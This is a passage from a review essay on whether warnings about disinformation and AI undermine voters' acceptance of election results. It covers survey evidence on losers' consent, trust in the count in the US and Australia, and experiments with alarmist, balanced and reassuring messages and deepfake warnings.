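Bäckström used the European Social Survey, which was interviewing people during 21 elections between 2004 and 2021, to compare people who answered just before the result became final with people who answered just after. The losers' satisfaction did not drop the next day, which suggests that their resentment does not peak on election night and then fade. Winners who were interested in politics became more satisfied at once, by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but this was not enough to produce a clear overall gap between winners and losers.

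Where the government changed hands, supporters of the outgoing government remained more satisfied than supporters of the incoming one for the first weeks. The new government's supporters became the more satisfied group only after that, and the gap was much larger among people who followed the news little than among those who followed it closely. Bäckström interprets this as a sign that people who followed the news little were taking their cues from politicians and friends, but he did not test that mechanism directly. Most of these elections also took place in established democracies with proportional voting, where losers usually have less at stake than under winner-take-all rules.

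If the same holds elsewhere, losers form their view of the system in the weeks when their leaders are explaining the defeat to them. An October warning about AI might then matter mostly in late November, when leaders could use it to explain the defeat. According to Schäfer and Wenker's review, the effects of losing also persist over time and deepen after repeated defeats.

### Who trusts the count in the United States

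American surveys more often ask about fraud and the accuracy of the count, and these questions come closer to measuring refusal of a result than questions about satisfaction do. In these surveys, doubt has moved from one party to the other. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe there had been fraud after Al Gore lost in 2000 and after John Kerry lost in 2004. Just before the 2020 election, the two parties trusted elections about equally. After Joe Biden won, Republicans became far more likely to believe there had been fraud.

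In *Losing predicts perceptions that elections were decided by fraud*, Tobin, Aronson and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to see fraud when their party loses, using real but obscure contests. In December 2022 they showed 2,896 Americans the results of six randomly chosen races for the House of Representatives, with the candidates' names, parties and shares of the vote. For each race, respondents said whether the winner was rightful or had "won due to voter fraud". Democrats seldom chose fraud, whichever party had won. Republicans chose it much more often, especially when the Republican candidate had lost.

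How narrowly the candidate had lost made no clear difference. This finding counts against the idea that people doubt close results most, which Simon and Altay proposed for AI. The 2020 presidential contest fits that idea better. According to research that Tobin and colleagues cite, Republicans had least confidence in the states that Donald Trump lost most narrowly. Voters probably have more reason to think about the margin in a presidential race, where a famous candidate disputes it every day, than in a list of House districts.

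Democrats showed no loser effect in 2022, so losing alone does not produce suspicion. Tobin and colleagues describe an "unprecedented campaign" of baseless fraud claims by Trump and his allies. Losing may make voters receptive to such claims, but someone still has to make the claims for suspicion to grow.

DeRagon and Tolbert used a large 2024 national survey to examine whether people thought officials had run the elections fairly. Among Democrats, who had lost, women had less confidence than men, while Republican men and women, now on the winning side, were about equally confident. DeRagon and Tolbert found the same difference between women and men in the losing party in 2020 and 2022.

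The 2026 midterms only partly fit the pattern of confidence following the winner. According to AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026), 55 percent of registered Democrats were confident in October that officials would count the votes accurately, down from 75 percent before the 2022 midterms, when their party held the White House. Republicans' confidence had risen slightly but was still lower than Democrats', even though a Republican was now president. That same month, two-thirds of Republicans expected enough fraud to determine which party controlled Congress, according to YouGov's *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud* (2026). Six years of claims about stolen elections had apparently left many Republicans suspicious even after their party won the presidency.

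According to ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026), about six in ten Americans were confident before the vote that officials would conduct the election fairly and accurately. Most, however, were not confident that Trump would accept the results if his party lost.

Fewer than half of Republicans considered the 2026 midterms "free and fair", even though Trump initially accepted the results, Parks (2026) reported on 20 November in *Trump initially accepted the midterm results*. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey published a day earlier, found that 81 percent of people who had voted for Republican candidates, and nearly all who had voted for Democratic ones, were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately. The two polls asked different questions of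 somewhat different groups, but the gap between them suggests that many Republicans trust their own polling place and distrust others, much as people think that false news fools strangers.

### How big a warning's effect would have to be

These surveys used different scales, so their findings are hard to compare with each other or with an experiment on warnings. The table converts the main findings to a scale from 0 to 100. The conversion is rough because people do not use four-point and eleven-point scales in quite the same way.

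| Comparison | Attitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Winners and losers in 92 democracies, end of the trend (Dawson) | Satisfaction with democracy | 10 |
| Winners and losers after 35 elections, allowing for party size (Tomic and colleagues) | Satisfaction with democracy | 5 |
| The same winners and losers | Support for each of two norms | 1.5 |
| National voters before and after losing office in New Zealand (Tomic and colleagues) | Satisfaction with democracy | 8 |
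| Winners and losers among the most populist Germans (Schäfer and Wenker) | Satisfaction with democracy | 12 |
| Most disliked party with no cabinet posts and with half of them (Blais and colleagues) | Acceptance of the result | 22 |

If an experiment found that a warning lowered satisfaction by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, that would equal 2.5 points on the scale used here, about half the adjusted gap between winners and losers and a third of the drop among National voters when their party lost power. That would be a substantial effect for a single message, but it would matter less if it wore off within days, because the winner-loser gap lasts for years. It would also be weak evidence about acceptance, which can shift by more than 20 points depending on which parties govern.

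The surveys provide a benchmark for the effect of public alarm on acceptance of election results, but they mostly can't measure that effect, because almost none of the researchers asked people whether they had heard warnings about disinformation or AI, or what they thought of them. Donovan and Bowler give social media disinformation as a reason to expect perceptions of electoral fairness to decline, but they found little sign that experts' ratings of election administration had fallen between 2012 and 2024.

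Comparing countries or years can't show whether the warnings make people less willing to accept election results. Governments that warn most may be the ones that face most disinformation, and in many countries the warnings multiplied while institutions weakened and politicians began to dispute results. American confidence rose at the height of the alarm. In the States United Democracy Center's *Survey* after the 2026 midterms, more people were confident that elections are free, fair and secure than at any time since the 2024 campaign. States United is an advocacy group that works with state officials on elections. The outcome of the vote may well explain the rise. The rise therefore doesn't prove the warnings harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they did great damage.

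Democrats' confidence fell 20 points between 2022 and October 2026, years in which AI became a standard subject of election warnings, but the timing alone does not show that the warnings caused the fall. Daemien Williams of Centreville, Illinois, the Democrat whom AP quotes, no longer trusted the results because he worried that Trump and other Republicans would intimidate voters or seize ballots.

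## Surveys linking worry about false information to trust in elections

Unlike the cross-national surveys, some researchers asked the same people both about misinformation (how much there was, or how easily it fooled others) and about their views of democracy or the election. People who worried more generally trusted less. But people can become worried because of an official warning, a lie they saw on Facebook or a lifelong low opinion of others. The link between worry and distrust is therefore only part of a case against warnings, which also needs evidence that warnings cause the worry.

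### One survey in March 2020

During the Democratic primaries of March 2020, Nisbet and colleagues surveyed 2,474 Americans online. Respondents rated their agreement with five statements about false or misleading news stories influencing other voters, and with five matching statements about themselves. The researchers measured satisfaction by averaging three answers about how democratic American politics was, how satisfied respondents were with the 2020 electoral process, and how satisfied they were with the way democracy was working.

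The more people thought that misinformation swayed other voters, the less satisfied they were. Other things being equal, someone one standard deviation above average in this belief was about a fifth of a standard deviation below average in satisfaction (standardised coefficient −0.22). The belief explained 4.7 percent of the variation in satisfaction beyond what the other variables explained. That is modest, and it was much the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

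Among Democrats and independents in the survey, those who followed political news more closely thought that misinformation had more influence on others. Among Republicans, attention to the news made no clear difference. Nisbet and colleagues suspect that attentive people hear more reports about the spread of misinformation, in which case the coverage itself would add to the worry. That is plausible, but people who follow politics closely also hear more actual falsehoods, and that could explain the pattern too. But among people with the same view of misinformation's influence, those who followed the news more closely were more satisfied with democracy.

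Nisbet and colleagues acknowledge that their survey, taken at one moment, can't show which attitude caused the other. Someone who thinks badly of most institutions and strangers will say both that democracy works poorly and that voters are easy to fool, even if neither opinion led to the other. The respondents had also signed up to a commercial survey panel, though this probably distorts the level of worry more than its link with satisfaction.

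### Following the same people

Two members of that team, Erik Nisbet and Chloe Mortenson, later worked with R. Kelly Garrett of Ohio State University on a study that addresses the problem of gloomy respondents. Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* describes the study's national panel, whose members answered the same questions eight times around the 2020 presidential election, at three-week intervals from September 2020 to January 2021. About 1,400 people answered the first round, and the analysis covers the roughly 670 who answered all eight.

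The method, a fixed-effects regression, compares each person only with herself. It treats her satisfaction in any round as the sum of a personal constant, an effect of her beliefs about misinformation in that round, and everything else. If her average over the eight rounds is subtracted from each answer, the constant disappears:

*satisfaction − her average satisfaction = b × (belief − her average belief) + the rest*

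Comparing each person's answers across survey rounds removes the influence of education, upbringing and lifelong distrust, even if nobody measured them. A woman who says in every round that misinformation is everywhere and that democracy works badly would strengthen the link between the two opinions in a single survey, but she doesn't affect this comparison because her answers never change. A man who becomes more worried about misinformation and less satisfied with democracy in the October round does affect it.

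Satisfaction still fell by about 0.10 points when a person's rating of how widespread misinformation was rose by one point, and by 0.13 points when their rating of its influence on others rose by one point. These changes are small. Someone who moved from one end of the five-point influence scale to the other would lose about half a point of satisfaction, and the standard deviation of satisfaction in a later survey by the same team was 1.8 points.

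The method doesn't control for anything that changed during those months. Trump lost, claimed fraud, and a crowd stormed the Capitol in January. These events could have led someone to tell YouGov, the firm running the panel, that month both that misinformation had more influence than she used to think and that democracy was working worse, without either opinion affecting the other. The researchers acknowledge that disappointment with democracy might also lead people to a more pessimistic view of misinformation, and they paired the panel with an experiment partly for that reason.

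The results by ideology fit the theory of losers' consent poorly. The link between presumed influence on others and dissatisfaction was strongest among liberals (−0.25), weaker among moderates (−0.09) and indistinguishable from zero among conservatives, whose candidate lost. If worry about misinformation mainly gave losers a reason to reject their defeat, the link should have been strongest among conservatives. Perhaps they had a simpler explanation for the defeat, since Trump was telling them that the count was crooked. The panel is also not a clean test of how losers react, because its first rounds took place before anyone had lost.

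*Perceptions of mis- or disinformation exposure predict political cynicism* found a similar pattern in an earlier panel. People who thought, two weeks before the 2018 US midterms, that they had seen a lot of false information were later more cynical about politics. Kate Kenski and her co-author Kim explain in the University of Arizona's *Misinformation May Breed Political Cynics* that they measured perceived exposure because fake news takes many forms and it is hard to record what people see without intruding on their lives. Perceived exposure also suits the question about alarm. Social media use and traditional news use both predicted perceived exposure, but social media use predicted it more strongly.

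Neither American panel asked whether people accepted the result. *Disrupting democracy* (Rossini, Mont'Alverne and Kalogeropoulos, 2026) tracked trust in the results in three rounds around Brazil's 2022 presidential election, but it studied belief in electoral falsehoods, not worry about them. A panel that asked the American questions and also measured trust in the results would come much closer to showing whether worry affects acceptance.

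### The Australian election of 2025

An Australian survey is the most useful on the difference between the campaign and the count. For *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions* (2025), Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues questioned 3,608 people around the start of the federal campaign and 3,720 in the ten days after the 3 May vote, including 2,361 who took part both times.

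Before the vote, 43.9 percent thought that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, would make elections less fair, and 10.5 percent thought it would make them fairer. Respondents were more pessimistic about elections than about anything else on a list of six, including the economy and society as a whole. The interviewers had introduced the question by saying that some people might worry about AI's risks, which may have influenced a few answers. Among those who had heard a lot about AI, 48.5 percent expected less fair elections, nearly seven points more than among other people. They were also more likely than others to be excited about AI in daily life, so the worry isn't just dislike of a new technology. It is unclear whether they had heard warnings or read about the technology for other reasons.

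After the vote, 77.9 percent said officials had counted votes fairly "often" or "very often", and 47.3 percent said people had often or very often spread false information about candidates and parties online. Biddle and colleagues then tested whether people who perceived more false information also judged twelve other aspects of the election more harshly, controlling for age, sex, education, background, vote and several political attitudes. The figures below are coefficients from an ordered probit model, which assumes a continuous opinion behind the five possible answers. They show roughly how many standard deviations that opinion worsens with each step up in perceived false information.

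| Complaint about the election | Link with seeing more false information (Biddle and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Candidates misused personal data | 0.49 |
| Foreign groups influenced the results | 0.31 |
| Someone bribed voters | 0.31 |
| Rich people influenced the election | 0.30 |
| Someone threatened voters with violence | 0.20 |
| Opposition candidates could not run | 0.19 |
| Observers saw irregularities in the counting | 0.17 |
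| Journalists' coverage was unfair | 0.17 |
| Access to national media was unfair | 0.08 |
| Votes were not counted fairly | −0.01 |
| Voters had no genuine choice | −0.02 |
| Election officials were unfair | −0.02 |

In Australia, people who thought there were many lies in the campaign were no more likely than others to think that officials had counted the votes unfairly. The margin of error excludes a link above about 0.05, so the link cannot be as strong as the one with foreign influence. This matters because a defeated politician who wants to overturn an election needs supporters who think the count was wrong.

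One row of the table does not fit this pattern. People who saw more false information were also more likely to say that observers had seen irregularities in the counting, and about a fifth of all respondents thought this happened often or very often. The two answers can be consistent, since a voter may know that officials occasionally misplace a bundle of ballots and still think the count is fair.

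Another explanation is the wording of the questions. Some people tick "often" whatever the question, so they say that false information was common, that irregularities were common and that officials often counted fairly. This habit makes the link between false information and irregularities look stronger than it is, and hides any real link with unfair counting. All the complaints that showed no link come from statements that praise the election, as one would expect if the habit played a part. The safest comparison is among the seven statements that describe something bad, because the habit inflates all of those alike. Among these, the link is weakest for irregularities in the counting. So people who saw a lot of false information probably did doubt the count slightly more than others, but their suspicion fell mainly on the campaign.

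Australia may be an easy case. The governing Labor party won again, and the opposition leader conceded on the night. The electoral commission's public register listed nine falsehoods about the process, including a claim about six million missing ballots and a video that supposedly showed an official erasing votes marked in pencil. But no major party leader took them up. Biddle and colleagues also didn't ask whether respondents accepted the result.

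Because many people answered twice, Biddle and colleagues could also compare worry about AI before the vote with attitudes after it. In May, 68.4 percent of those who had expected AI to make elections less fair were satisfied with democracy, against 78.1 percent of the others. Disappointment with the result can't have caused a worry that people had already expressed in early April. But this part of the analysis controls only for characteristics such as age, education and place of residence. It leaves out how people voted and how satisfied they were before the election, although the interviewers had asked about satisfaction in every round. People who worried about AI in April may already have been just as dissatisfied then. When the model included both worry about AI and seeing false information, the link with worry was only about a third as strong as the link with seeing false information,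 and it was only marginally significant.

Among Australians as a whole, satisfaction with democracy rose from 67.1 to 73.3 percent over the same weeks. Worry about AI did not stop an ordinary, undisputed election from raising their opinion of democracy.

### How common the worry is

Australians are not unusually worried about AI interference in elections. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 percent of people across 47 countries worry that AI content and bots are manipulating elections. The study surveyed 48,340 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*. The Australian figure was 57 percent, according to KPMG (2025), the accounting firm that collaborated on the study. A few months later, Biddle and colleagues found that 43.9 percent of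 Australians expected AI to make elections less fair. The 13-point difference probably reflects the wording of the questions more than a change in opinion, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single percentage.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked US respondents about eight possible harms from AI, including phone scams and care by robots. Respondents were most concerned about realistic but false photos and audio that someone could use to manipulate an election. Almost 40 percent were "extremely concerned" and another 18 percent were "very concerned".

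Eurobarometer's *Protecting and promoting democracy* (2025) surveyed 26,410 people across the European Union in May 2025. It found that 79 percent were concerned about voters basing their decisions on disinformation, and 67 percent about someone manipulating election results. The gap between the two concerns varied by country. In Sweden, 89 percent worried about voters relying on disinformation, the highest share in the EU, but 51 percent were not concerned about manipulated results. In Spain, 87 percent worried about the first and 86 percent about the second. The survey does not explain why Spaniards worry about both, and their worry about results may have nothing to do with disinformation.

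The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. In Euronews' *Is EU democracy under pressure* (2026), Pawel Zerka of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned against over-interpreting another result of the same survey, in which 42 percent chose foreign manipulation and disinformation as one of the most serious challenges to democracy. He thinks the question reveals a good deal about what the European Commission, which ordered the survey, considers a challenge. The same caution applies to a newer figure from the European Commission (2026), which reports that 87 percent of Europeans agree that online manipulation, including disinformation, foreign interference, AI-generated content and deepfakes, threatens democratic processes. It is difficult to say no to a question that covers so many things.

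These levels of worry are so high that worry can't often lead people to reject results. If it did, majorities in dozens of countries would be disputing their elections. The worry might still matter for a minority, or have no effect until a politician uses it, but the percentages alone are a poor measure of danger.

### Which way the link runs

Losing an election may lead voters to believe that false information was widespread. The Australian data contain signs of this. After the election, people who had voted for the conservative Coalition, the Greens or another party were more likely than Labor voters to say that false information was common. People who thought that politicians in the government were corrupt were also more likely to say so, and those who expected the new parliament to represent people like them were less likely. Biddle and colleagues think such political attitudes are as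 likely to cause the belief about false information as to result from it.

A rough calculation suggests that losing could explain only part of the link between thinking false information common and being less satisfied with democracy. The Australian model implies that a Coalition voter was about 10 percentage points more likely than a comparable Labor voter to say that false information was common. The calculation generously assumes a difference of 15 points, in an electorate with equal numbers of winners and losers. In this electorate, 55 percent of losers and 40 percent of winners think false information common, 65 percent of losers and 80 percent of winners are satisfied with democracy, and the two opinions are unrelated within each camp. Then 71 percent of the people who think false information common will be satisfied, compared with 74 percent of everybody else. Losing alone therefore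 produces a gap of two or three points, while Biddle and colleagues found a gap of nearly eight, 69.2 against 77.0 percent.

General distrust is a more plausible explanation for the link between worry about false information and dissatisfaction with democracy. Thinking that government politicians are corrupt predicted the belief about false information better than any vote choice did, and people who think so are unlikely to be satisfied with how democracy works. The American panel controls for lifelong distrust, and some link between worry and dissatisfaction remained, but it can't control for distrust that grew during the autumn of 2020.

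Social media use may matter as well. Maese and Jones (2026), in *Election Concerns Run High Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, report a survey of more than 23,000 Americans by the polling company Gallup between April and June 2026. Among people who spent three or more hours a day on social media, 65 percent were concerned that ballots would not be properly handled, counted or secured, compared with 48 percent of those who used none. Heavy users also have more chances to see false claims and warnings about them, so social media use could by itself produce a link between worry about misinformation and worry about ballots. Concerns also differed by party. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about the handling of ballots (66 against 52 percent), and Democrats were more concerned about political leaders pressing officials to change outcomes (77 against 56 percent). Gallup's questions did not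 cover AI.

People may worry about false information because the threat is real. Sander van der Linden of the University of Cambridge told Euronews that the media amplify concern about foreign manipulation but that the concern is warranted. If real falsehoods cause the worry, they may also make people dissatisfied, and blaming those who warn about them would be unfair.

Evidence suggests, though not decisively, that people overestimate how much false information they encounter. Hameleers and Garnier Ortiz (2026), in *Risk Perceptions of Misinformation Exposure Across Platforms, Issues, Modalities, and Countries*, asked 3,718 people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, the United States, Spain and the Netherlands how much of the information they encountered was false or deceptive. Estimates were high in all seven countries, but reviews of research on actual exposure put the share below 1 percent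 of what people read and watch. Hameleers and Garnier Ortiz don't conclude that the public is wrong, because those reviews rely mostly on text and on richer countries, and leave out much of the false imagery on social media.

People can also see false information often even when it makes up a small share of what they see. Someone who scrolls past 200 items a day, half a percent of them false, sees one false item a day. She would be right to say, as 28 percent did in the Eurobarometer survey, that she comes across disinformation every day or almost every day.

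## Experiments on warnings and reassurance

Surveys can't easily show whether worry about false information makes people distrust elections or the reverse. Experimenters address this by choosing at random who reads a warning. If the readers then judge democracy more harshly than people who read nothing, their party or upbringing can't explain the difference, because random assignment spreads those characteristics roughly evenly across the groups. The experiments are somewhat artificial, since participants usually read one message on a screen, about a subject they have heard of many times before, and answer questions minutes later.

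### An alarmist article and a balanced one

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch came closest to testing whether a warning makes people less willing to accept election results. On 9 May 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT, they recruited 1,800 Americans through the survey company Prolific, dropped ten who failed an attention check, and randomly divided the rest into three groups. The control group of 604 read no article. Another 596 people read a news-style article that stressed the dangers of online disinformation, cited academic studies often used to illustrate them, and described how governments had assessed and reacted to the threat. The remaining 590 read an article that cited the same studies in almost the same words but added other well-known studies, which found that online disinformation reaches few people and has limited effects. Both articles were about disinformation in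 general, not AI, and neither contained anything false.

The "balanced" article is probably better evidence about reassurance than about a warning that gives the danger and its limits equal weight. In a trial run, the researchers asked 150 other people how big a problem the article made false news out to be, from 1 (no problem at all) to 7 (an extremely big problem). The alarmist article averaged 6.72 and the balanced one 2.19, so readers evidently took the balanced article to mean that disinformation was a small problem.

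The table shows how each article changed the average answer compared with the control group. All scales run from 1 to 7, and brackets show 95 percent intervals.

| Attitude (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch) | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation is a big problem | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Satisfaction with democracy | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |
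| Importance of accepting election results | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.12) | +0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30) |
| Support for free debate | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.09) | +0.01 (−0.18 to 0.20) |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.09) | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) |
| Support for restricting false information online | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | +0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |

The alarmist article did not raise the perceived threat much, probably because people who had read nothing already rated it 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. The balanced article lowered the perceived threat by almost five times as much as the alarmist article raised it.

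The drop of 0.19 in satisfaction is about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or between a third and two-thirds of the usual gap between winners and losers. It is also uncertain. If the article had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 4 times in 100 (p = .041), and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ask others to check whether the finding holds. They tested the article's effect on six attitudes besides perceived threat, and two results passed the usual 5 percent threshold, satisfaction and support for restrictions. If the article affected none of the six and the answers were unrelated, at least one result would pass about a quarter of the time, but two or more would pass only about 3 percent of the time. So the article probably had some effect, but the confidence interval for the drop in satisfaction runs from almost zero to twice the estimate.

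It isn't clear that the alarmist article worked by making people more afraid of disinformation. In the control group, people who saw a bigger threat were less satisfied with democracy, and the correlation (−0.18) corresponds to roughly 0.2 points of satisfaction for each point of perceived threat. If the articles had worked only through perceived threat, the alarmist one should have lowered satisfaction by about 0.04 points, but satisfaction fell by 0.19. The balanced one should have raised satisfaction by about 0.17 points but did not raise it, though the interval around the estimate just about allows for such a rise. Perhaps reading something gloomy about their country leads people to give gloomier answers about it, whatever they conclude about disinformation. Such an effect might wear off within the hour.

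#### The question about accepting results

To measure acceptance, the researchers asked how far people agreed that "It is important to accept election results, even if the winning side" keeps making arguments based on proven falsehoods. They added the second half because few people would object to the statement without it. The average answer was 4.28, barely on the side of agreement, and opinions differed widely.

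Jungherr and Rauchfleisch predicted that the alarmist article would lower acceptance of election results. It lowered the average by 0.10 points, which could not be distinguished from zero. But the interval also includes −0.19, the drop in satisfaction, and extends to a loss of about 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Readers of the two articles differed by 0.18 points on acceptance and 0.19 on satisfaction, but answers about acceptance vary more, so chance could more easily have produced that difference. The experiment can rule out that one alarmist article turns large numbers of people against accepting results, but not that it lowers acceptance as much as satisfaction.

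The statement mentions a winner who lies, so even the control group, which read no article, received a mild warning just before answering. This could hide part of the article's effect. The statement also concerns a principle, not the result of a real election. It covers only lies told to voters, so the answers don't show what people would do if they doubted the count. It also specifies no particular loser, and the average combines people whose candidate lost in 2020 with people whose candidate won, although losers' consent depends on the first group.

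### Messages meant to reassure

If alarm does harm, telling people that the danger is small should help. Nisbet, Mortenson and Garrett tested this in October 2022, shortly before the US midterms, in the second part of the study that Northwestern University summarises. Four groups each saw a different infographic, which described online election misinformation as either common or rare, and as either persuasive or unpersuasive. A fifth group saw no infographic. The analysis covers 2,177 people.

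The version in which misinformation was rare and unpersuasive lowered satisfaction with democracy by 0.38 points, more than any other version, although the researchers had expected it to raise satisfaction. The two versions in which misinformation was common each lowered it by 0.26 points, and the version in which it was rare but persuasive lowered it by 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. The four versions did not differ reliably from one another, so any mention of the subject seems to have lowered satisfaction by about the same amount.

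Nisbet, Mortenson and Garrett suggest three explanations. People may find it disheartening to learn that misinformation can't account for the country's troubles, because they conclude that something worse must be wrong. They may have disbelieved the message and reacted against it, and participants did rate the reassuring infographic as less credible and accurate than the others. Or years of bad news about misinformation may have led people to think badly of democracy whenever misinformation is mentioned.

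Differences in who was excluded could also explain why the four groups that saw infographics were less satisfied with American democracy than the control group. The researchers assigned about 650 people to each of the five groups and lost roughly a third of the total, partly through attention and comprehension checks. Only people who had seen an infographic had to pass a comprehension check. If people who pass such a check also tend to be more critical of American democracy, the infographic groups would look less satisfied even if the infographics had changed nobody's mind. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and race, which would remove some of this difference but not necessarily all of it.

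The experiment also gives little support to the idea that presumed influence causes the harm. Participants who thought misinformation was common were less satisfied with democracy. After the researchers accounted for this belief, participants who thought misinformation swayed other voters were not noticeably less satisfied than anyone else. This comparison isn't randomised, and the infographics hardly changed beliefs about other voters, so the result doesn't refute the theory. But losing voters who think others have been fooled are central to the argument against warnings, and the experiment found little sign of them.

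*Too Much Alarmism*, a conference abstract by Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in Austria and the Czech Republic, with 2,300 people in each country. An alarmist message portrayed misinformation as an imminent threat to democracy, a balanced one acknowledged the threat but stressed what individuals could do about it, and a reassuring one played the threat down. The alarmist message made people more worried about democracy and more polarised than the other two did. The balanced message made them more willing to speak up against false claims. None of the three had a significant effect on satisfaction with democracy. Eberl and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

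To compare the three experiments, the next table expresses the changes in satisfaction in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ.

| Experiment | Most alarming message | Most reassuring message |
|---|---|---|
| US, May 2022 (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch) | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| US, October 2022 (Northwestern University) | −0.14 | −0.21 |
| Austria and Czech Republic (Eberl and colleagues) | no significant change | no significant change |

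The American experiments found a small drop after an alarming message, but the European one did not. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected larger effects in countries where people hear less alarm than Americans do. If Austria and the Czech Republic are such countries, that expectation was wrong, at least for satisfaction.

The American experiments got different results on reassurance, plausibly because some messages were more credible than others. The balanced article cited the evidence for alarm before the evidence against it, and it greatly changed readers' views of the threat. The infographic, shown in October of an election year, said misinformation was rare and harmless. People had heard the opposite for six years, and many seem not to have believed the infographic. None of the three experiments found that a calming message made people more satisfied with democracy. Reassuring people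 afterwards does not seem to undo whatever harm a warning does.

### Being told that a foreign country interfered

The messages so far dealt with misinformation in general, but officials sometimes announce that a particular country is trying to help a particular side. Tomz and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, tested how Americans react to such revelations. According to Election Law Blog's description of the study, they surveyed 2,948 adults in March and April 2018 and asked them to imagine the 2024 presidential election. Participants read that China, Turkey or Pakistan had either stayed out of the election or intervened, with endorsing a candidate as the mildest form of intervention.

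When the foreign country stayed out of the election, 5 percent disapproved of its behaviour. An endorsement, which involves no deception, raised disapproval by 35 percentage points. Reactions depended heavily on who benefited. Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute, reports that disapproval among Democrats rose by 53 points when the country endorsed the Republican and by 26 points when it endorsed the Democrat. For threats, the increases were 71 and 38 points. Republicans reacted similarly. The double standard remained even when the country manipulated information, campaign money or voting machines.

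Faith in democracy also fell, and it fell more when the foreign country sided with the other party. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that news of interference could widen the winner-loser gap. The general warnings in the other experiments named no beneficiary and gave neither party a particular reason to feel cheated. An announcement like the one Americans heard in October 2026, that Russia is targeting Democrats, does name a side. However, participants did not see a winner, and one of the interventions they read about was tampering with voting machines, which would be a good reason to doubt a count.

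In *Russian meddling in U.S. elections*, Ross, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022) gave 916 American social media users news about the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 presidential election through social media. Greater concern about such disinformation lowered satisfaction with democracy, and they conclude that news of its impact can also affect trust in election results.

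### General scepticism

Warnings could also teach people to distrust genuine evidence. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two online experiments on this in 2020. For the first, they filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and made a deepfake version of the same speech. Each of the 1,396 participants saw one of the two videos, and half saw a short warning above it. The warning began "Computer scientists are increasingly concerned" about deepfakes and explained that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

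Participants rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points among people who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 among people who saw the genuine video, so it did not help people tell the two apart.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002, in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants in the analysis knew that he was a Republican, so the clip was surprising enough to look suspicious. The warning raised the share who called it a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 percent. In the first experiment, it had raised the share who recognised the actual deepfake by almost the same amount, from 24.2 to 35.4 percent. People who had seen the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

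The experiments probably overstate the effect of warnings in everyday life. A sensible reader takes a deepfake warning placed directly above a video as a hint about that video, which a general warning heard on the news three weeks earlier doesn't provide. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge this gap in time, but add that real voters may hear far more than one warning. They also note that in January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump suggested that the video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake. A concession by her own candidate may be the best evidence a losing voter has that the defeat was real.

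In November 2023, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups for an experiment reported in *Echoes of Doubt* (2025). One group watched a two-minute video on how to make fake news with two publicly available AI tools, ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The example was a false report that a court had convicted Vladimir Putin of war crimes. The second group watched a video on making art with the same tools, and the third watched no video. All participants then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four items were genuine, and the researchers had made the other four with AI.

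People who had seen the video about fake news were more likely to call an item fake, whether it was fake or not. The odds rose by a factor of 1.16, which amounts to about 4 percentage points. Their ability to tell genuine news from false did not improve, and it was barely better than guessing in all three groups. The group that saw the art video fell in between and did not differ reliably from either other group. Many viewers of the fake-news video wrote that it had scared them.

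This effect is much smaller than the 10 points in the Romney experiment, and it depends on the method of analysis. Tulin and colleagues found it when they compared all of the more than 7,000 answers in one model, but when they calculated a single score for each person's tendency to say "fake", the groups did not differ significantly. They cite Hoes and colleagues (2024), who found that some of the most widely used remedies for misinformation reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical.

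Warnings about false news don't have to make people sceptical of all news. *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions* reports an experiment in the Netherlands and Belgium with short messages that taught people how to judge news. Some messages focused on fake news, some on reliable news, and some on both. All three kinds made people more resistant to a false article without lowering their trust in accurate ones, and the mixed message also led people to rate accurate articles as more accurate than before. The deepfake warning and the Canadian video told people that fakes were possible but didn't help them recognise one. People who can't tell which items are fake can be more careful only by believing less of everything.

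### An unfinished test in Australia and Canada

One experiment combines AI, warnings and a question about election results. Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025), in *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, registered a plan for it before analysing any data, which prevents researchers from choosing their hypotheses to suit the results. In December 2025 they set out to ask about 3,500 Australians to imagine a federal election in an invented country. After the vote, somebody investigates how campaigners used AI. The scenario varied in three ways, with three possibilities for each:

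- The investigator was the electoral commission, a group of independent fact-checkers or a social media platform.
- False information made with AI dominated online content about the election, made up a moderate amount of it, or was hardly present.
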